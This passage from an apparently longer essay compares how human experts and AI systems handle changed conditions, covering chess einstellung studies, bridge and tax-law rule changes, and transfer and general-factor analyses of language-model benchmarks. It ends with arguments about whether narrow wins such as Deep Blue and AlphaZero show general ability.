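All six grandmasters found the short mate, but by the formula used earlier for unbeaten runs, a perfect score in so small a sample is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The curve the researchers fitted to all the experts' results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the short mate, and a master 12%.

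Differences in effort do not explain the results. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found one after a median of seven more seconds, while the players who failed searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up.

Experts also underestimate the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players, who predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of masters and no candidate masters found it. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) quote one player who, on learning of the missed three-move mate, said "No, it is impossible" and insisted that the two positions must be different.

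### More ordinary chess problems

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, so Bilalić and colleagues ran a second experiment with more typical tactics and asked players for the best move. On four problems that also contained a familiar but inferior move, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Class A, B and C players, who saw versions without the familiar move, scored 91%, 66% and 47%. The familiar move again reduced the stronger players' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations lower in skill.

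On a fifth, easier problem, every expert found the best move, and only the weaker players chose the familiar one. Whether an expert gets stuck on a familiar solution therefore depends on how hard the better one is for that person to find.

A third experiment tested whether players could abandon an exception they had just applied. Twelve specialists in a chess opening saw a position in which a standard plan works, then one in which a misplaced bishop makes the plan bad. All twelve solved both. In the last position, the bishop was still on the wrong square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and everyone else failed. Most of those who failed had considered the plan and rejected it.

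Bilalić and colleagues explain these results by a two-stage process in which memory supplies a move and a brief search then checks for a better one. Because a chess player's search is short and starts from moves that come to mind easily, the first stage affects the second, as it does with KataGo's network and search.

Better memory seems to help the strongest players at both stages. In the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters saw the best move immediately in half the cases, compared with 25% for masters and 9% for candidate masters. This is hard to explain if every past example of a solution competes to come to mind, as in some theories of skill, because the familiar solution has the most examples and should nearly always win. Bilalić and colleagues think top players store patterns in enough detail for a small feature of the position to bring up a rare solution first.

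### Eye movements and obvious mistakes

In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that a stuck player's first idea keeps directing the eyes towards information that fits it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players, whom they call novices. Each person had up to three minutes per problem to choose White's best move. In four of the problems, one corner of the board resembled a well-known checkmate, but a black piece prevented it and the best move was elsewhere on the board.

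In one of the four problems, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. Those eight experts kept looking at that corner of the board throughout, as the novices did. The other nine experts gradually looked elsewhere and found a better move. Interviews afterwards showed that two of the experts who chose the familiar move, and four of the novices, had not realised that the checkmate didn't work.

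In the other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that people look for something new when they can see that their first idea fails, but have no such prompt when it is merely adequate.

The equal split between experts and novices comes from a single problem, so it is weak evidence that the two groups are equally vulnerable. A familiar move that is a blunder prompts a player to look further only if the player can see why it is bad. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' problems, the familiar move loses the game by force, yet only 13% of candidate masters found the right move.

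### New rules in bridge and tax law

In all of these experiments, people played ordinary chess. In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg instead had experts and novices play modified versions of bridge against a computer. Bridge is a card game in which two pairs of players compete to win rounds called tricks. Some modifications changed how the cards appeared, while others changed the deeper structure of play.

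According to Bilalić and colleagues, experts had more trouble than novices with the deep changes, while novices had more trouble with the perceptual ones. Kilov instead summarizes experts as generally suffering more from any rule change. In both accounts, experts suffered more than novices when the structure of the game changed.

But experts also had more points to lose. If a rule change lowers an expert's score from 80 to 60 and a novice's from 40 to 35, the expert has lost four times as many points but is still much the better player. Bilalić and colleagues report that the bridge experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. The study is therefore evidence both that expert habits interfere with new rules and that much of the skill survives.

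Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair reason not to call the experts inflexible at bridge, but the results are just as relevant to how much skill people keep when the rules change.

Tax law is a more realistic example because governments do change it. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared introductory tax students with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms in three experiments. Kilov reports that the practitioners were worse than the students at using a new law that made an earlier rule on deductions obsolete. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) adds that the new rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning, while the students learned quickly and improved.

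This is the clearest case of experts falling below novices at something close to their usual work. The students probably did better because they had no old rule to ignore. The result doesn't mean that they were better at tax law, since most of the law had not changed. The practitioners would probably have caught up after using the new rule for a while.

Other reports of experts doing worse than novices have weaker support. A 1995 study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, supposedly because their work had taught them to think about not spilling. Bilalić and colleagues note that a better-controlled replication found the opposite.

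In sport, experts can fail at a task that seems easier than the one they trained for. Professional baseball players regularly hit balls travelling at over 153 kilometres an hour. According to Kilov, they could not hit pitches from the Olympic softball champion Jenny Finch, who throws a larger ball at about 110. Kilov attributes this to differences in the field and the style of pitching. Both the batters and the Pong agent that lost when its opponent stood still had probably come to depend on cues that were no longer there. The comparison is loose, however, because a softball pitcher stands closer to the batter, which cancels much of the advantage of a slower ball.

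Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements, would allow a cleaner test than any of these. Memorised openings become useless, but nearly all the other rules and tactics stay the same. One could measure the loss of skill by comparing Chess960 results with those predicted by ordinary ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven at ordinary chess. If they won only seven in eleven at Chess960, the gap would have shrunk to about 100 points, and three-quarters of the advantage would have come from knowledge that depends on the usual starting position.

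### Entrenched and adaptive experts

Psychologists disagree about whether expertise makes people less flexible. Erik Dane argues that it does, in a theory called cognitive entrenchment. As people become experts, their knowledge of the field grows larger, more detailed and more interconnected. Constant use also makes that knowledge more stable, so an expert settles on a best way of solving a problem and struggles to change it.

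Dane proposed two remedies. Experts can work in a part of their field where conditions keep changing, or they can spend more time on tasks outside the field. The first is much like training a game agent on varied levels. According to Trinh, nobody had tested either remedy by 2019.

Trinh thinks motivation also matters. Experts are under pressure to protect their reputations, so they may avoid unfamiliar methods that could make them look incompetent. Trinh surveyed a small sample of healthcare professionals and found that this concern partly explained why experts were less flexible. Experts who described themselves as humble seemed more flexible as their expertise grew. But the study relied on ratings of people's behaviour and did not test how well they performed after a change.

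Bilalić and colleagues take the opposite view, that the cure for inflexibility is more expertise, because the strongest players in their experiments were the least likely to get stuck. They cite a similar pattern among bushfire-fighting experts, who made opposite predictions about the same fire depending on how the researchers presented the problem. Only the most senior expert resolved the contradiction.

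An older distinction may help reconcile these views. In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out standard procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why the procedures work and can change them when necessary. On this account, the kind of expertise matters more than the amount, and varied work could prevent the entrenchment that years of the same work could produce.

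The chess results do not show whether practice makes players more flexible, because they compare different people at one point in time. Grandmasters may have become flexible through practice, or flexible people may be more likely to become grandmasters. Much of their flexibility also seems to consist of knowing a larger number of rare patterns. When the best move did not come to mind at once, the top group still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters, but the top group was also searching with more chess knowledge.

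A large store of patterns helps chess players with rare positions, but it would help less if the rules changed and made many of the patterns misleading. What happened to the tax practitioners is closer to a rule change. Bilalić's results and Dane's theory can therefore both be right, since Bilalić's results concern unusual problems under familiar rules and Dane's theory applies most clearly when the rules change.

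### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement for much of his career, while Gary Klein studied experts who made good decisions under pressure. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

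By this standard, an experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse deserves some trust, because there are probably early signs that commanders can learn. A trader's feeling about a share price deserves much less, because the price would already reflect any public information that could reliably predict it. Even in a regular environment, experts may lack practice with an unusual case. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

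People can have expertise in one part of their job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein consider this normal among professionals. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can't usually tell whether an intuition comes from skill. But experts can sometimes notice that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern and start to reason more carefully.

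These conditions also apply to game agents. Go is completely regular, so KataGo meets the first condition, but it had too little practice with large rings of stones to meet the second. Its high confidence just before it loses a ring is, like a person's confidence, a poor guide to whether it is right.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without handwashing in between, and was spreading the disease. Similarly, if both copies of an agent in self-play share a misjudgement, their games will seem to confirm it.

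### Human and machine failures compared

The table compares some of these results with the failures of game agents. The last column shows how less skilled people did under the same conditions.

| Expert or agent | Change | Effect | Less skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess masters | A familiar mate is also available | 18% find the shorter mate, compared with 100% without the familiar one | Players below candidate master all missed it |
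| Bridge experts | New rules | Deep changes hurt them more than novices | Novices still played worse |
| Tax practitioners | A new law replaces an old rule | Their reasoning got worse | Students did better |
| KataGo | An adversary that builds rings | Lost 97.3% of games | A novice beat the adversary |
| PPO in Freeway | All cars stopped | Score fell from 31 to 8 | Volunteers rose from 18 to 36 |
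| IMPALA in Pong | Opponent still while the ball approaches | Score fell from 9 to 6 | Volunteers rose from −15 to −12 |

The worst drops in machine performance are much larger than the human ones. When a familiar solution was available, chess experts performed on a single problem like players rated about 600 points lower, and in the smothered-mate position the move they chose still won. KataGo loses whole games to its adversary, and PPO scored nothing in Kangaroo after the monkeys were removed. But IMPALA's results in Pong show that not every agent collapses.

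Agents also fall below the level of beginners more often than human experts do. Among the human studies, only the tax experiments clearly show experts doing worse than beginners. One reason may be that people bring general knowledge to a task as well as specialised skill. A bridge expert who faces a new rule still understands the instructions and the aim of the game, and can stop to think. PPO had only what it had learned from the screen and the score in one game, so it had no other knowledge to use when that stopped working.

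Human experts differ most from frozen agents in how they recover. When the smothered mate became unavailable, masters found the shorter mate in an average of 44 seconds, and candidate masters in two minutes. Shin Jin-seo recovered from a first defeat by KataGo within the same match. A frozen agent like KataGo can't adjust until its developers retrain it.

People do not always recover quickly, though. Most of Luchins's participants saw that the long method had stopped working but still did not find the short one. In the opening experiment, specialists who had correctly rejected a plan in one position kept rejecting it when it had become the best choice. Some language models got stuck in a similar way in the gem game. When a familiar answer is good enough, neither a person nor a machine gets any sign that there is something to correct.

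The contrast in recovery is also less sharp for language models, which can change their approach during a task without changing their parameters. In Learn2Play Bench, they recovered from setbacks less often than people did, but often enough to be much closer to human players than to a frozen Go program.

Researchers have also searched much harder for weaknesses in KataGo than in human experts. KataGo's adversary trained against it for about a million games, with free access to its evaluations. The chess experiments used a handful of positions that would trouble most strong players, and none of the positions targeted a particular person. Researchers can't play a million games against a fixed copy of a grandmaster, so the worst-case performance of human experts is unknown. The human figures are closer to average-case results, so comparing them with KataGo's losses to its adversary probably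 exaggerates how much more robust people are.

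## How well one high score predicts others, in people and in models

The experts described so far faced changes within their own field. People often make the wider claim that anyone who excels at one task will do well at quite different ones. This claim could be supported by what psychologists call transfer, where practising one task makes a person better at another. It could also be supported by a correlation, where people who are good at one task tend to be good at another, for whatever reason.

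Neither correlation nor transfer between two skills implies the other. Tall people tend to be better at both basketball and picking apples, but basketball practice won't help anyone reach a higher branch. Conversely, reading helps with almost every school subject, but in a class where every child reads equally well, it can't explain why some children get better marks. Researchers can measure a correlation just by testing many people on both tasks, but to measure transfer they have to train one group and compare it with another.

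### Transfer in people

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. The practice helped much less with the new figures than with the old ones. They concluded that training on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Psychologists now speak of near transfer when the tasks are alike and far transfer when they are not.

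*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes an extreme case, a student who practised recalling digits in the laboratory for more than 230 hours and went from repeating lists of 7 digits to lists of 79. He was a long-distance runner and had learned to group the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. But when he was given letters instead, he could recall only about as many as anyone else.

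The student's skill did extend to other memory tests with digits, where he matched memory experts who had trained all their lives. Chase and Ericsson describe a similar side effect in experts at mental arithmetic, who have to hold intermediate results in their heads and can usually recall two or three times as many digits as other people. Both cases fit Thorndike and Woodworth's conclusion, because the tasks that improved all involved digits.

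Many companies and schools have hoped that training could improve general cognitive ability. *Cognitive Training* defines cognitive training as the use of mental exercises or demanding activities for this purpose. Researchers have tested memory exercises, video games, music lessons and chess. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues drew on earlier meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies. They found that memory training improves performance on similar memory tasks. Its effect on reasoning, speed and language was small at best, and fell to zero once they corrected for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

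If one group trains for six weeks and the comparison group does nothing, the trained group may do better on the final test simply because its members expect to. An active control group reduces this placebo effect by spending the same time on another engaging activity, which makes expectations more equal. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, pooled 41 studies with 2,375 children. Training produced small to medium gains on memory tasks, but reasoning and school results were essentially unchanged when the comparison group was active.

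Some researchers reply that an average hides programmes that work. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* found lasting gains on memory tasks and a very small, marginally significant gain in reasoning, with effects that varied by the type and amount of training. *Cognitive Training* argues that study results will differ by chance even if every programme has the same effect, so researchers should check for real variation before trying to explain it. Sala and colleagues found no real variation in far transfer after their corrections. This is strong evidence against the usual programmes, which last for weeks, but weaker evidence about years of schooling, which teach things that many other tasks require.

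### Chess skill and reasoning

Even without far transfer, a high score at one task can be evidence of ability at another. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) pooled the available studies of chess players in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Its correlations with short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge were between 0.22 and 0.25.

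A correlation *r* turns into a prediction if both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average:

predicted reasoning score = r × chess score

Given a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning, a player 3 standard deviations above average in chess, better than about 99.9% of people, has a predicted reasoning score 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 standard deviations above average. On an IQ-style scale (average 100, standard deviation 15), that is about 111, and nearly a quarter of the population scores higher.

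The prediction is also very uncertain. Among people with the same chess score, reasoning scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.97, compared with 1 in the whole population. If the scores follow a bell curve, this player has about a 23% chance of being below average in reasoning and a 1% chance of being at least as exceptional in reasoning as in chess.

The correlation is even weaker among strong players. It was 0.14 for ranked players, compared with 0.32 for unranked ones. It was also lower for adults (0.11) than for young people (0.32). A ranked player whose skill is 3 standard deviations above the average for ranked players would therefore have a predicted reasoning score only 0.42 standard deviations above that group's average. Selection may explain part of the drop among ranked players, since a correlation usually shrinks when everyone in the sample is already good at the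 task.

Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) presented the result as evidence that intelligence, and not just practice, plays a significant role in chess. Intelligence can play that role and still predict chess skill only weakly. A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in reasoning account for about 6% of the differences in chess skill (0.24²). Since chess lessons do not seem to improve reasoning, the link probably exists because people who reason well learn chess more easily, or because something else helps with both.

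### The general factor in people

Mental tests correlate with one another more strongly than chess does with any of them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for it. A common way to calculate such a factor is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the factor's share of the total variance is

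[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

For five unrelated tests this gives 20%, so only a share well above that suggests the tests are related. For five tests that correlate at 0.4, it gives 52%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for human tests at 40–60% and notes that factors from quite different sets of tests rank people in almost the same order.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the pattern. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if the mind had many small, independent abilities and the tests used overlapping samples of them. Thomson's account resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's account of transfer because both depend on what the tasks share.

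Standard intelligence tests include digit recall because people who do well on it without practice tend to do well on other tests too. Training can break this correlation. The runner who learned to recall 79 digits did so by a method that works only for digits, so his score was no longer evidence that he would do well on other tests.

### One factor across language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported positive correlations and a general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Later studies with other models and benchmarks found the same pattern, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used benchmark results for 156 models.

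| Population | Tests | Share of variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | Typical sets of mental tests | 40–60% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*) | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

The studies calculated their factors in different ways, so small differences in the last column mean little. Not every study has found a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three, which its researchers called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so models that did well on comprehension also tended to do well on the other two.

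*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* suggests that language models show a large general factor because many benchmarks measure much the same thing, rather than because models have more general ability than people do. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to speak of general achievement rather than general ability, since the benchmarks mostly reward knowledge that a model acquired in training, and they found little sign of fluid reasoning.

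### Newer and larger models

If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged 6 to 16, they would find a very large general factor, because 16-year-olds do better at everything. They avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Studies of language models usually mix old and new models, and the newer ones are better at nearly everything.

Krakauer found that a model's release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Even if the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, their shared link to release date would produce a correlation of √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58.

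Krakauer then subtracted the trend over time from every score and repeated the analysis. The average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, and the largest factor explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. So models that score above the trend on one benchmark usually score above it on the others.

Size could still explain much of what remains. Krakauer adjusted only for release date, and companies often release large and small models at about the same time. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. In the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. A larger model with more training gets better at both arithmetic and history, even if improving its arithmetic would not improve its history.

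Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. One factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. These samples are tiny, and Krakauer treats conclusions from them as provisional.

Krakauer's evidence that models trade one skill against another is also weaker than it looks. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a factor that weights all the benchmarks about equally forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. For K benchmarks with similar variances, the average remaining correlation must then be about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for the five benchmarks here. The negative average is therefore mostly a result of removing the factor.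 The individual correlations are more informative, since mathematics scores still correlated positively with science scores, and arithmetic scores with coding scores.

### A single capability score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the general factor into a tool for prediction. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that the model's score is

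σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and the slope is 3, it scores 82%. The capabilities, difficulties and slopes were fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best available models had improved by about 0.55 units a year.

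One number per model describes the scores well. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. But the team had used these same scores to set the numbers. In a further test, they repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores, and the results they report correspond to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Even then, the method could use other scores to estimate how capable the model was and how hard the benchmark was.

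The method can't predict a score on a new benchmark, because it can't estimate the benchmark's difficulty or slope until some models have taken the test. It can only predict which models will do better than others, and correlations in general have the same limit. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, and ranking the models by capability would not have predicted scores that low.

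The capability score did predict one measure outside the 38 benchmarks, a model's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks the model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which they had time horizons and tested it on the rest. Their score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. Several results together are therefore better evidence than one, even for programming, which is close to what the benchmarks test.

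The exceptions show where models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, found a second factor in nearly the same data and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

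Developers may also train for the tests. If every company practises on the same ten benchmarks, scores on all ten will rise together but won't help predict the score on an eleventh. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. This is reassuring about crude cheating, but the comparison could miss training on whole types of problem, such as competition mathematics, because that could raise scores on both groups.

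### Ability profiles

A single score doesn't show why a model that solves hard mathematics problems fails at an easy-looking puzzle. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a profile of 18 scores, one for each demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. They wrote a scale for each demand, and GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

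A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half of the questions right. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is below the question's demand, and its high ability on the third scale does not make up for that.

The profiles differ in ways that a general factor would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length before answering were clearly better at logic and at questions about other people's beliefs. The ratings also suggest that benchmarks correlate so strongly because they draw on the same abilities. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of knowledge and several other abilities. As in Thomson's explanation of *g*, such tests will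 correlate whether or not one ability lies behind them all.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method's predictions by training a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. It used a question's ratings to predict whether the language model would answer correctly. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the statistical model assigns a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

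| What the method had to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

A rival method, a language model trained to predict success directly from a question's text, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and much further on unfamiliar benchmarks. Rating the demands therefore helps most when the questions are new. The predictions got worse mainly for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think the 20 benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions.

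Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims that its method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the method's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was 0.85. The results all come from models released by early 2025, and the questions hardly tested navigation or long interaction, so the results are weak evidence about how well the method would predict an agent's success at an unfamiliar game.

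The ADeLe Team, which produced the profiles, argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI. The mix of human abilities changes slowly, but a new generation of models appears every few months. Factor analysis also can't reveal an ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, because the ability causes no differences between them. The team similarly objects that Ho and colleagues' capability score depends on the other models and benchmarks in the data. In the *Nature* version of their study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that the factor studies allow only rough, qualitative guesses about new tasks.

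This criticism is fair, although Ho and colleagues checked how much their choice of benchmarks mattered. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The profiles don't depend on other models, but each one requires thousands of results from the model being profiled, and people still had to choose the 18 scales.

### Specialists outside the population

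Every correlation in these studies describes language models that learned from broad collections of text and then took the same tests. KataGo became strong at Go through training that improves nothing else, and no model in the sample was trained that way. Even if skill at Go had a correlation of 0.9 with skill at mathematics among language models, applying that figure to KataGo would wrongly predict that it is excellent at mathematics, when it can't read a question or write down a number.

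The human correlation between chess and reasoning does not apply to chess programs. A chess champion who is poor at reasoning puzzles can still hold a conversation and cook a meal, because nearly all people learn to do these things whether or not they play chess.

Optimising a language model system for one benchmark can also take it outside the population that the studies describe. Ho and colleagues left out heavily optimised systems, such as the many programs built around a model to do well on SWE-bench Verified, because their results would have given a misleading capability score. The entries built specially for the ARC-AGI-3 competition are specialised in this way, and the general factor gives no reason to expect them to write good code.

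A developer also can't tell from a correlation whether teaching a language model Go would improve its mathematics. To find out, the developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with Go and one without, and compare them. Onoda and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested WARC with and without its earlier training on other ARC-AGI-3 games. The training helped, but the games all use the same grid and controls, so this was near transfer.

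## Arguments from a narrow win to general ability

The correlations between language models' scores can't be applied to a program like KataGo, which learned nothing but Go. To argue from such a program's wins to general ability, one has to ask how likely the wins would have been without it. A win supports generality only so far as a specialist would have been less likely to achieve it. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

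new odds = old odds × P(win | general) / P(win | specialist)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before a match an observer gives a 10% chance that a new program is a general system and a 90% chance that it is a specialist. The observer thinks a general system would win with probability 0.9 and a specialist with probability 0.6. The program wins, which moves the odds that it is general from 1:9 to 1:6, a probability of only 14%. The observer then changes the game without retraining the program, and expects a general system to succeed with probability 0.7 and a specialist with probability 0.05. Success multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability that the program is general to 70%.

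| Evidence | Probability if general | Probability if specialist | Belief that the system is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the match | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Wins, then succeeds on an unseen variant | 0.7 | 0.05 | 70% |
| Wins, then fails on the unseen variant | 0.3 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Wins, then succeeds on a variant close to its training | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19% |

More wins in the original game would add very little evidence of general ability. A specialist that has beaten the champion once will probably do it again, so the two probabilities for a second win are almost equal. A variant is also much less informative if training covered something like it, as the last row of the table shows.

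Bayes' rule doesn't supply the probabilities, so people who accept the same match result can disagree about them. Most disputes over what chess and Go programs have shown are disagreements about how likely a specialized program was to win.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Many early researchers thought that a specialized program had almost no chance of succeeding at chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed, more specifically, that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

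If the observer in the example had shared this view and given a specialist a 1% chance of winning, the same win would have raised the probability that the system was general from 10% to 91%. That inference would have been valid, but the 1% was far too low. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it won by examining about 200 million positions a second and judging them by rules its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

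Hofstadter had assumed that a machine would need the same abilities people use to play chess, which they also use elsewhere. He changed his mind before the 1997 match. After Deep Blue won a single game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess".

Success at some tasks can still be evidence of generality, even though specialists eventually mastered chess and then Go. Engineers could build Deep Blue because they knew years in advance what it would have to do. A specialist is much less likely to succeed at a task that its developers couldn't foresee.

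### Dreyfus and Mitchell on first steps

A win by a specialised system can still matter if it is a step towards a general one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had been too quick to claim such steps since the 1950s. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he objected to the assumption that all improvements lie on one continuous path that ends in human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

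Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, listed the same mistake first among four common fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her examples of supposed first steps were Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Both Mitchell and Dreyfus expected progress on narrow tasks to run into the obstacle of common sense.

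Little of what makes today's general-purpose models work came from Deep Blue or Watson. GPT-3, however, led to GPT-6 through more training, more data and some new methods, and GPT-6 is better at nearly everything. Dreyfus and Mitchell were right that a narrow success need not be a step towards anything, but their argument gives no way to tell which successes are. People could already see in 2020 that GPT-3, unlike Deep Blue and Watson, did many tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

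### Whose generality AlphaZero showed

Silver and colleagues argued that their method was general. In *Science* in 2018, they described AlphaZero as a step towards a system that could learn to master any game. DeepMind soon extended the method with MuZero, which learned its own model of a game instead of searching with the exact rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also played 57 Atari games well. This strengthened the evidence that the method was general, but not that any trained agent was, because each game still needed its own training run.

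Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, questioned how much of the systems' success came from learning. DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, started with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Marcus replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that its designers had built in a great deal. They gave it tree search, chose a convolutional network that suits a grid, and used the fact that a Go position keeps its value under rotation and reflection.

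AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, which don't hold in chess, but kept the search, which matters because KataGo without search is only about as strong as a weak professional. Built-in knowledge makes a specialist program more likely to win without making its moves any worse, but the win is then weaker evidence of what the learning method could do in a field where nobody knows what to build in.

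AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated since 2008 whether a small project could improve an AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a few insights about architecture to be enough, while Hanson expected general intelligence to need a great many separate tools and much detailed knowledge.

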